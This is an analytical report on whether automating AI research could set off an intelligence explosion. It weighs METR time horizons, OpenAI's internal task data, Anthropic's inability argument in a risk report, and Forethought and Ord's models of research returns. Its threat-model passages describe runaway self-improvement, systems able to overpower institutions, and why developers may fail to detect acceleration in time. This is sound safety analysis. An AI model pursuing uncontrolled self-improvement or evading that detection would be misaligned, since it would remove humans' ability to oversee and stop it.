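People who expect some AI research to keep needing humans usually point to choosing what to work on, judging whether results are good, and running long projects with unclear goals. The evidence on choosing problems is mixed. In September, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its coding agents' output. It later asked researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models had come from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that for GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested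 a change. Researchers in later training stages and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.

One of the researchers had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. Results on TasteVal, a benchmark that tests judgement about experiments, give some support for that doubt, but they depend heavily on the measure used. *2027*, a newsletter essay by The Random Archivist, reports that AI performance on TasteVal's measure of experimental compute had recently been doubling about every three months. On a stricter measure, the final quality a model reaches on a fixed budget, the doubling time was 14.6 months.

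METR has tried to put a price on AI's research ideas using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR compared how much a person and an AI must spend on labour, experiments and running the AI to get the same improvement. The AI's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two do equally well. People needed about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training 1% to 1.5% faster. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original. Stronger models have come out since, so the dollar figures are probably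 out of date.

The best data on judging results and on long tasks are from the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates how often agents completed OpenAI researchers' real requests without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives some of the breakdown by type of work, and the Russian site iXBT adds two more rows in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

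| Type of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Analysis ranks above several kinds of engineering in this table, which doesn't fit very well with the common picture that AI has mastered code but lacks judgement. The length and difficulty of the tasks probably explain part of this, since answering a question is a smaller job than rebuilding the software that serves a model to millions of people. Researchers also told OpenAI that agents are weak at research judgement and at planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to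 correct. In OpenAI's earlier data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

### How METR measures time horizons

The usual yardstick for long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method after finding that the time a task takes a human expert is a strong predictor of whether a model can do it. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long people with the right skills need for each. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

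$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a human, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, where the chance is 50%. With $h$ at 4 hours and $\beta$ at 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, and the model may finish the same tasks in minutes.

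*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for the last estimate is 5 to 66 hours. Estimating a horizon requires tasks that the model usually fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. In February 2026, METR acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people 8 hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had just re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks, and the new figures mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. So the method was fairly stable for older models but became unreliable for the most capable ones. The estimate for Mythos Preview, roughly 16 hours, was at the upper edge of the range the tasks could measure.

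In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that models had exhausted the test only at a 50% success rate. He argues that there was plenty of room left at 80%, which would matter more to an employer. He is right, and Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only about 4 hours.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty climbs steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A period of fast doublings may partly reflect where a model was on the scale.

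A longer test would not close the gap between test tasks and research. METR rated its tasks for messiness on a 16-point scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that the average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found similar results for its tidier and messier tasks, but none was as messy as a real research project. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of other differences. A program can score every task, no task involves working with other agents, and few require using a scarce resource sparingly or penalize mistakes. The same test applied to successive models does show that something is improving quickly, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that almost nothing of substance can be learned from the graph. But the test can't show how far that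 improvement extends into the messy part of research.

### METR's November update

METR's latest update tries to cover more of that part. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research, and found that those abilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, while judgement lagged behind coding.

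In one of the new tests, models designed evaluations of AI systems, the kind of work METR itself does. METR's staff scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results fit Epoch AI's earlier finding that the measured acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. METR's staff relied on their own taste, and designing evaluations is only one kind of research. But those limits don't easily explain a complete failure, which is about the best evidence available that public models still fall short on judgement, though Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models in-house.

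Testing costs more when tasks are long or require judgement. Skilled people must first do the long tasks to provide a human time for comparison. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for the speedrun, one person's attempt at a 40-hour task costs $6,000. Tests of judgement need experts to grade every answer, and experts disagree.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that companies' internal data show that the benchmarks are badly misleading. OpenAI and Google have published how often agents succeed on their researchers' real tasks. From these figures, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

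For comparison, he uses a rule of thumb that every 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index has corresponded to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Applied to current models, the rule gives horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, or roughly 9 and 6 hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

Some of this gap comes from whose time is counted. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam himself notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates are for an expert who knows the project, only a factor of three or four is left to explain.

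The choice of 80% also matters a great deal. METR's curve, fitted to the two task lengths that OpenAI reported (taking their midpoints as 2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. These results support Naam's claim that progress has been slow and are close to his own figure, though the match is partly luck because of his adjustment. But the same curves give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which means it doubled roughly every five months, not far from the four months METR found on its benchmark. A curve fitted to two points gives only a rough estimate, and the 80% figures lie well outside the data. Even so, the results suggest that agents have quickly become better at completing long tasks some of the time, while their reliability on short tasks has improved slowly.

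A researcher who can check the output can get a lot out of an agent that succeeds half the time, because trying again takes little effort. But an agent working alone has nobody to catch its errors. If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 80% of the time, the project succeeds about 11% of the time, unless the agent notices and fixes its mistakes. So Naam's argument is stronger against the claim that AI will soon do research alone than against the claim that it is already speeding research up.

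Defenders of the trends reply that several separate measures all show exponential growth. Hanania quotes a critic making this argument in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, but sides with Naam. The internal data also have weaknesses. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the September figures used a random 2% of conversations. Researchers also change which tasks they assign, which OpenAI says may explain part of its improvement. This could just as well hide some improvement, because researchers who trust an agent more will give it harder problems of the same length.

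### The argument from inability

A company can use such limits to argue that its models are safe, on the grounds that a model that can't replace researchers can't set off a runaway loop, whatever its motives. Anthropic relied on this argument to assess Claude Opus 4.6 in its February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the premise was that the model could not easily automate the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers.

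The support for the premise was thin. Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to show any limit. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, who were asked, for example, whether the model could fill an entry-level post within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field in the months since its release.

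METR's other objection is that the step from premise to conclusion in Anthropic's argument leaves out the possibility that AI research could speed up a lot before AI fully automates it. For example, if AI did 90% of the work on every project and people did the rest, AI couldn't replace any researcher, but research could still go up to ten times faster.

Anthropic did address partial speed-ups later in the spring, when it estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Staff were then reporting a fourfold gain, so doubling the pace would take about a fortyfold gain. Redwood Research thought fivefold would be enough, and the autumn results favour its estimate. METR found that the pace had about doubled by October, when staff were reporting a twelvefold gain, which was probably an overestimate. Claude was not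 fully autonomous in any part of the work in August, so Anthropic could still have truthfully said that it couldn't replace its researchers.

An argument that a model is unable to do something sets an upper bound on its abilities, so it also has to use the top of the estimated range. For Opus 4.6 that was 66 hours of human work, well over a working week. In January, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the existing evidence was not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that extreme scenarios might be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

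### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI can no longer rely to the same extent on its models being incapable of AI self-improvement. In its 17 November safety report, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for this capability, one level below Critical, and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. According to The Random Archivist, Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating in this category. GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside Astra, did not reach High.

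In one test, the models rewrote the training process for a small language model. GPT-6 Astra cut the training time by an average of 43%, and Sol cut it by 15%. Earlier models gained only about 1% in METR's speedrun, but they started from code that volunteers had already optimised heavily. Much of Astra's lead over them may come from its easier starting point, and much of it may be real. A second experiment, RSI Arena, gave ten AI agents an untuned language model and a budget, and asked them to turn it into an assistant. All ten succeeded, and the best assistant, trained by Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap to a reference model that people had tuned. This shows that AI can carry out much of a known procedure, which is easier than inventing a better one.

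OpenAI's researchers already value the agents highly. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 polled preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model. In a separate OpenAI survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team to keep the best coding agents for three months. By definition, the company would give up the whole team for a superhuman AI researcher.

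## The feedback loop and its sensitivity to small errors

Suppose AI took over all the research that people at Anthropic and OpenAI still do or supervise. Progress would jump at first, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. After that, it might or might not keep getting faster. Better software lets the company run more AI researchers on the same chips, which speeds progress up. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

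The research nonprofit Forethought gives an example of this race in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A company has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of its software, so after two months the company can run two researchers on the same chips. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the next two need 6 and 18 papers and take 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the infinite series adds up to 8 months.

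Improvements get harder to find whether progress speeds up or slows down. Each doubling provides twice as many researchers, so progress speeds up if the next doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it needs more.

### Deriving the doubling times

Toby Ord, who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain economic growth. For AI software it reads

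$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\delta L^{\lambda}S^{1-\beta}$$

where $S$ is software efficiency (how much AI labour a given chip supplies), $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\beta$ is above zero and makes ideas harder to find as software improves. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. With a fixed number of researchers, growth gets slower and slower in percentage terms. Jones's economy keeps growing exponentially only because its population does.

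The simplest case is $\lambda=1$, where research parallelizes fully, so twice as many researchers get twice as much done. Adding up the law over time then gives

$$S\propto E^{\,r},\qquad r=\frac{1}{\beta}$$

where $E$ is all the research effort so far. This $r$ is the returns parameter, the number of doublings of software efficiency that each doubling of cumulative effort produces. If $r$ is 2, doubling all the work ever done on AI software makes the software four times as efficient. The definition is the same whether people or machines do the work, so researchers can estimate $r$ from the past.

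When AI does all the research, labour is the number of chips $C$ times the efficiency of the software that runs on them:

$$L=C\,S$$

If the stock of chips is fixed, each doubling of $S$ also doubles the workforce.

The doubling times follow from these two equations. For $S$ to double, $E$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much new effort as the one before. A workforce twice as large supplies that effort. If $T_n$ is the time the $n$th doubling takes, then

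$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n}=\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}$$

The two effects cancel at $r=1$, so every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. Each doubling takes longer than the last if $r$ is below 1, and less time if $r$ is above 1. In thesecond case, the curve goes to infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Forethought's two examples correspond to $r$ of about 0.63 and 1.71.

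Ord also uses the letter $r$, but for the exponent in the combined equation, which is $2-1/r$ when $r$ is the returns parameter, as it is here. The two both cross from slowing to accelerating at 1 but differ everywhere else. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literally infinite result. The usual view is that the equation could describe a long stretch of the curve and then stop applying.

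### What ten doublings would take

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes 3 months.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 74 months | 418 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months | 9 days |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. According to Forethought, effective training compute, which combines growth in chips and in software efficiency, has recently risen about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold gain is roughly three years of progress at that pace. A company would make that much progress in ten months if $r=2$ and in six years if $r=0.8$. In the slower case, growth in chips would have to continue to avoid a slowdown.

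The answer is therefore about six years if $r$ is 0.8 and a year and a half if $r$ is 1.2. Estimates of $r$ are much less precise than the gap between those two values. The 90% range for computer vision, one of the better-studied fields, is 0.8 to 2.4, which in this example gives anywhere from 74 months down to 9 months.

A forecaster can go wrong by using only the middle of the range for $r$. With $r$ at exactly 1, the chance of ten doublings within two years is zero. If $r$ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, the average is still 1, but the chance is 50%.

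All the times in the table are also proportional to the length of the first doubling, so they would shrink to a third if it took one month instead of three. Forethought estimated the doubling time of AI software at about six months in 2025 and guessed that full automation might cut it to a month or two. The table below gives the gain in software efficiency during the first twelve months.

| First doubling | $r=0.8$ | $r=1$ | $r=1.2$ |
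|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 times | 16 times | 31 times |
| 1 month | 114 times | 4,096 times | No limit after about 9 months |

Progress that slows down over time can also be fast at first. In one of Forethought's examples, $r$ is 0.7, the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month, and each later doubling takes 35% longer. Software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in the first ten months, and the systems being improved can already do all of AI research. So showing that $r$ is below 1 would rule out a runaway curve but not a very dangerous year.

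### What the simple model leaves out

The equation $L=CS$ leaves out human researchers. While people still do part of the work, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by less than a factor of 2. If it raises effort by a factor of $2^{\varphi}$, with $\varphi$ between 0 and 1, the ratio of successive doubling times becomes $2^{1/r-\varphi}$, and progress accelerates only if $r$ is above $1/\varphi$. With $\varphi$ at 0.5, $r$ would have to be above 2. As AI takes over more tasks, $\varphi$ rises towards 1. A company could therefore see each gain from AI fade for years and then cross the threshold without any change in $r$, because AI had taken over the last few tasks that needed people.

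Imperfect parallelization, where researchers get in each other's way, makes both the fizzle and the explosion milder. If $\lambda$ is below 1, past data give $r=\lambda/\beta$, the threshold stays at 1, and the ratio of successive doubling times becomes $2^{\lambda(1/r-1)}$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, ten doublings take 46 months at $r=0.8$ and 16 months at $r=2$, compared with 74 and 10 months when $\lambda$ is 1.

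The returns parameter can also change. It has to reach zero eventually, since software on a fixed set of chips can't improve forever. Suppose $r$ starts at 1.2 and loses 0.05 with each doubling. The doubling time falls from 3 months to 2.2, then climbs to 3.3 by the tenth doubling, so the acceleration ends by itself. The ten doublings take about 26 months, compared with 19 if $r$ stayed at 1.2. Forethought argues that the sooner full automation arrives, the more likely it is that $r$ will still be above 1, because less of the possible improvement will have been used up.

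How much improvement is possible is mostly guesswork. Forethought assumes that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation, which is 20 to 53 doublings. If that is right, the ceiling is too high to prevent an explosion. At $r=1.2$, the first 20 doublings take 25 months and amount to six years of progress. Ord lists several lower ceilings, such as the best that neural networks of any kind can do, or a lack of training data for some skills. Progress might also stall early because of some limitation in the AI that started it. The power-law equation can't represent any of these limits, because its returns shrink smoothly and never reach zero.

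Forethought's main argument against a low ceiling compares AI with the brain. The first systems able to do all of AI research will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses in growing up, which means that much more efficient learning must be possible. This is good evidence that such systems could be improved, but weaker evidence that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could find the better methods within months, since evolution took a very long time to find the brain's. One author at Forethought also looked for shortages of training data severe enough to stop an explosion from accelerating, and doubted that any existed.

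The last omission makes the simple model underestimate how much progress could accelerate. AI could also improve chip designs and help build chip factories, and Forethought points out that these feedback loops could make progress accelerate even if software alone could not. But they run more slowly, so software matters most over a period of months.

### The time each generation takes

The derivation also treats progress as continuous, as if each improvement immediately put better researchers to work. In practice, a company has to design, train, test and deploy a new model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one pass through this loop the generation time, and it varies widely between kinds of improvement. AI might rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, but a new pretraining method takes months to yield a benefit, and a successor to today's most advanced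 chip-printing machines could take decades.

Ord's main result is that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every generation takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each adds a finite gain, so the year's total is finite, however large the gains are.

Infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time only if the generations shorten fast enough. If they last 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit. If they last 1 month, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is two months, and even a fixed gain per generation would produce a singularity. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI systems did all the work of doubling chip speeds, and ran on the chips they improved, the doublings might take two years, then one, then six months, and the series would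 end after four years.

Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a floor. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, but it would then settle into a fast exponential and finally level off.

A floor on doubling time makes less difference to the near-term risk than this might suggest. At $r=2$ in the table, the tenth doubling takes four days, too short to train a frontier model from scratch. If no doubling could take less than a month, the ten would take 14 months instead of 10. At $r=1.2$, the total would still be 19 months, because none of the first ten doublings is shorter than a month. A floor of three months per doubling would matter much more, because every value of $r$ above 1 would then give 30 months. But a single generation could bring more than one doubling. Ord's theorem rules out an infinite result, but it doesn't limit how much a company could gain in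 its next five generations.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining wouldn't stop progress from accelerating, because a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could make its runs a third as long and still put ten times as much effective compute into each. Retraining could still cause a long delay, though. In Forethought's spreadsheet model, it makes an explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if that run lasts 30 days. Except under very extreme assumptions, the explosion lasts more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second.

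Forethought describes this as a rough research note and has limited confidence in the numbers. If they are about right, the risk within any fixed twelve months is lower, because the explosion would finish in that time only if AI took over all of the research near the start. But this report's definition of the risk doesn't require the explosion to finish, and systems able to overpower institutions might appear before it does.

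### Ord's case that an explosion is improbable

In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Ord says that recursive self-improvement will probably not cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds the possibility credible. He doubts it mainly because AI research involves much more than programming and simple experiments, and because there is a good chance that it still needs major breakthroughs that AI can't supply. A programmer knows what the program should do, but a researcher often doesn't know which change to a model's design would solve a long-standing problem. Ord therefore thinks even instantaneous programming might not bring advanced AI much closer.

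His other reason would apply even if AI could do everything that researchers do. Nearly everyone expects progress to level off eventually, either because it reaches some limit or because the systems become too complex to improve. The open question is whether progress will accelerate before it levels off. Ord finds an explosion "quite plausible" in this case but doesn't think the answer is clear.

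The best reply is that the danger doesn't require the curve to bend upwards for long or to approach a singularity. Ord accepts much of this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* he points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress each year. In the interview he also cites a rule of thumb from his colleague Tom Davidson, a co-author of several of Forethought's papers, that the most likely result is about five years of progress in one year and then a plateau. That counts as an intelligence explosion as this report defines it, so part of the disagreement is over which curves to call intelligence explosions.

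Forethought also disputes that the feedback loop needs breakthroughs. Its model relies on the ordinary improvements that have made AI software steadily more efficient for years, with the gains fed back into AI development. If many small changes are enough, AI that is good at testing them could keep the loop going without a breakthrough.

The evidence on breakthroughs is slowly shifting against Ord. In July, he said there was little sign of AI doing the more creative part of research. By November, a few OpenAI researchers were crediting Codex with ideas, though METR still found public models weak on judgement. Ord's first reason therefore still has some force for the next few months, but one or two new models could invalidate it.

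Ord's argument also gives a best guess, not an upper bound. In the interview he says he can't rule out that transformative AI, which he describes partly as AI able to take over the world if it wanted to, will arrive within nine months, though he thinks a later date is more likely. Someone who accepts everything he says about the mathematics could still reasonably put the chance of an explosion in the coming year at several per cent.

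### Why early data cannot settle it

Software efficiency is hard to measure, so a company that plans to stop if its doubling times shrink may not be able to tell the regimes apart early on. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The table below applies the same proportional error to each of the first five doublings, again starting from 3 months.

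| Doubling | True length at $r=0.8$ (measured range) | True length at $r=1.2$ (measured range) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0 months (1.9 to 5.3) | 3.0 months (1.9 to 5.3) |
| 2nd | 3.6 (2.2 to 6.2) | 2.7 (1.7 to 4.7) |
| 3rd | 4.2 (2.7 to 7.4) | 2.4 (1.5 to 4.2) |
| 4th | 5.0 (3.2 to 8.8) | 2.1 (1.3 to 3.7) |
| 5th | 6.0 (3.8 to 10.5) | 1.9 (1.2 to 3.3) |

The ranges overlap until the fifth doubling. If the first three measurements came out at 3.5, 3 and 3 months, they would fit both columns, although one column leads to a fizzle and the other to a singularity after 27 months.

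Fitting a trend through all the measurements works better than comparing them one at a time, but it is still slow. If the true value of $r$ is 1.2 and the errors are independent, a typical 95% interval for $r$ would be about 0.7 to 3.2 after three doublings (8 months) and 0.9 to 1.7 after five (12 months). The interval would exclude 1 only after the seventh doubling, in the sixteenth month. By then software would be 128 times as efficient as at the start, and the next seven doublings would take less than seven months. Halving the measurement error would let the interval exclude 1 only about three months sooner.

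This calculation is generous because Epoch AI's interval is for an average over more than a decade, and a single doubling that lasts a few months is probably harder to measure. But a developer has better data about its own models than outsiders do.

The choice of measure adds another problem, because the same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the standard player rating. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Measures of general AI ability have the same ambiguity. Ord shows that taking logarithms doesn't change whether a curve has a singularity, but it can change whether growth looks faster than exponential, which is the sign people would see first.

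Even precise measurements cannot show whether growth will reach a singularity without an assumption about the shape of the curve. The answer depends on how returns behave along the whole curve, and early data cover only its start. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, there would never be a singularity, though many people would take the early figures for the start of one. The measure would still be about 300 times its starting value after a year, so the absence of a singularity would be little comfort.

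Rising automation can also make $r$ look higher than it is. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and that during each doubling AI takes over enough extra tasks to raise research effort by half, on top of the gain from better software. Each doubling then takes 0.79 times as long as the one before, the same as at a fully automated company with an $r$ of 1.5. Once AI had taken over every task, each doubling would take 1.19 times as long as the last. The doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR measured fits both a loop that will run away and one that will slow down once AI has taken over the remaining tasks.

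## Estimating returns to research and the limit set by computing power

Let $r$ be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The self-improvement loop speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Nobody can measure $r$ under full automation, because no company has yet run its research on AI labour alone. Economists instead estimate it from past data, by comparing how fast AI software improved with how fast research effort grew.

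The calculation is a division. If both have grown at steady rates, then

$$r=\frac{g_S}{g_E}$$

where $g_S$ is the yearly growth of software efficiency and $g_E$ that of research effort, both in logarithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take efficiency to triple every year and effort to triple too, which makes $r$ exactly 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, has efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, and gets 1.07.

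Tadepalli's 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. At the bottom, each doubling of efficiency takes 2.3 times as long as the last, and at the top it takes about two-thirds as long. Other researchers have made the same comparison for different kinds of software. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, produced the estimates for language models and one of those for computer vision.

| Estimate | Software studied | Central value of $r$ | Range |
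|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Recent AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Forethought, second report | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Forethought, first report | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central values are a little above 1, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates share data. Two of them use computer vision, and Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth combines earlier results on vision and language models with newer ones. Language models are the most relevant field, and their range is the only one in the table that is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise.

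### Why the estimates are so loose

Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly, so analysts usually work out how much of the growth in AI capability extra compute explains and credit the rest to better algorithms. Any mistake about compute therefore carries over into the estimate of progress. Different definitions of progress also give very different answers. The table applies Tadepalli's figure for staff growth to four of these definitions.

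| What counts as efficiency | Yearly gain | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that makes models better for the same training compute | 10-fold | 2.7 |
| Compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Compute needed to pretrain a model to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Only the gains that also appear in small training runs | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |

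The last row comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Almost all of that gain came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, and only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of size.

The second row is the most relevant to the feedback loop, because the computing power needed to run a model determines how many AI researchers fit on a chip. Tadepalli emphasizes it most for that reason. But the estimate comes from the prices of a small set of open models over about a year and a half, and its 90% interval for $r$ runs from 0.5 to 2.2.

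The denominator, growth in research effort, is no better measured. Staff counts for AI companies include people in sales and operations. Companies have published little about training compute since 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data at all on how much they spend on running AI for their own research. That spending is no longer negligible. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing fivefold a year and efficiency has grown only threefold, $r$ is about 0.7 instead of 1.

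Staff and chips have also grown together. Staff has grown roughly two to three times a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3 times, so the historical record can't show which of them produced the progress. That hardly mattered while both were growing, but it would matter in a software explosion, because labour would multiply while the stock of chips stayed almost the same.

Suppose that labour, chips and efficiency all tripled every year. This record would fit if research effort depended only on labour, in which case any $r$ above 1 would make AI progress accelerate. It would fit equally well if doubling labour alone multiplied research effort by only $2^{0.4}$, a 32% increase, with chips supplying the rest. Progress would then accelerate only if $r$ were above 2.5.

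The formula also assumes steady growth, but growth has not been steady in 2026. Tadepalli's inputs cover different periods, with most of the data on staff starting in late 2022 and the data on running costs starting in April 2024.

Tadepalli combines these uncertainties in a simulation. In his model, an explosion happens only if AI software becomes more efficient to run fast enough and the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks fast enough. Neither improvement is enough alone. With only the first, the tasks AI can't do would limit the benefit of extra AI labour, and with only the second, a fixed AI workforce would have to cover more and more tasks. He estimates how fast the human share is shrinking from METR's time horizons, so his estimate shares their weaknesses as a guide to real research. Of 200,000 random draws from the plausible ranges, 85% met the condition on tasks,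 56% met the one on efficiency and 49% met both.

The 49% shows how little the published evidence constrains the answer, and Tadepalli stresses that it is not a probability of an explosion. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth did.

### Whether harder ideas mean a fizzle

In 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of self-improving AI and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. They also showed that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last, even though progress has sped up.

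The phrase comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Sustaining that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The pattern may not hold everywhere. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) find that American firms' patents per unit of research input have been rising. They trace the slowdown to the part of firms' growth that is unrelated to patents.

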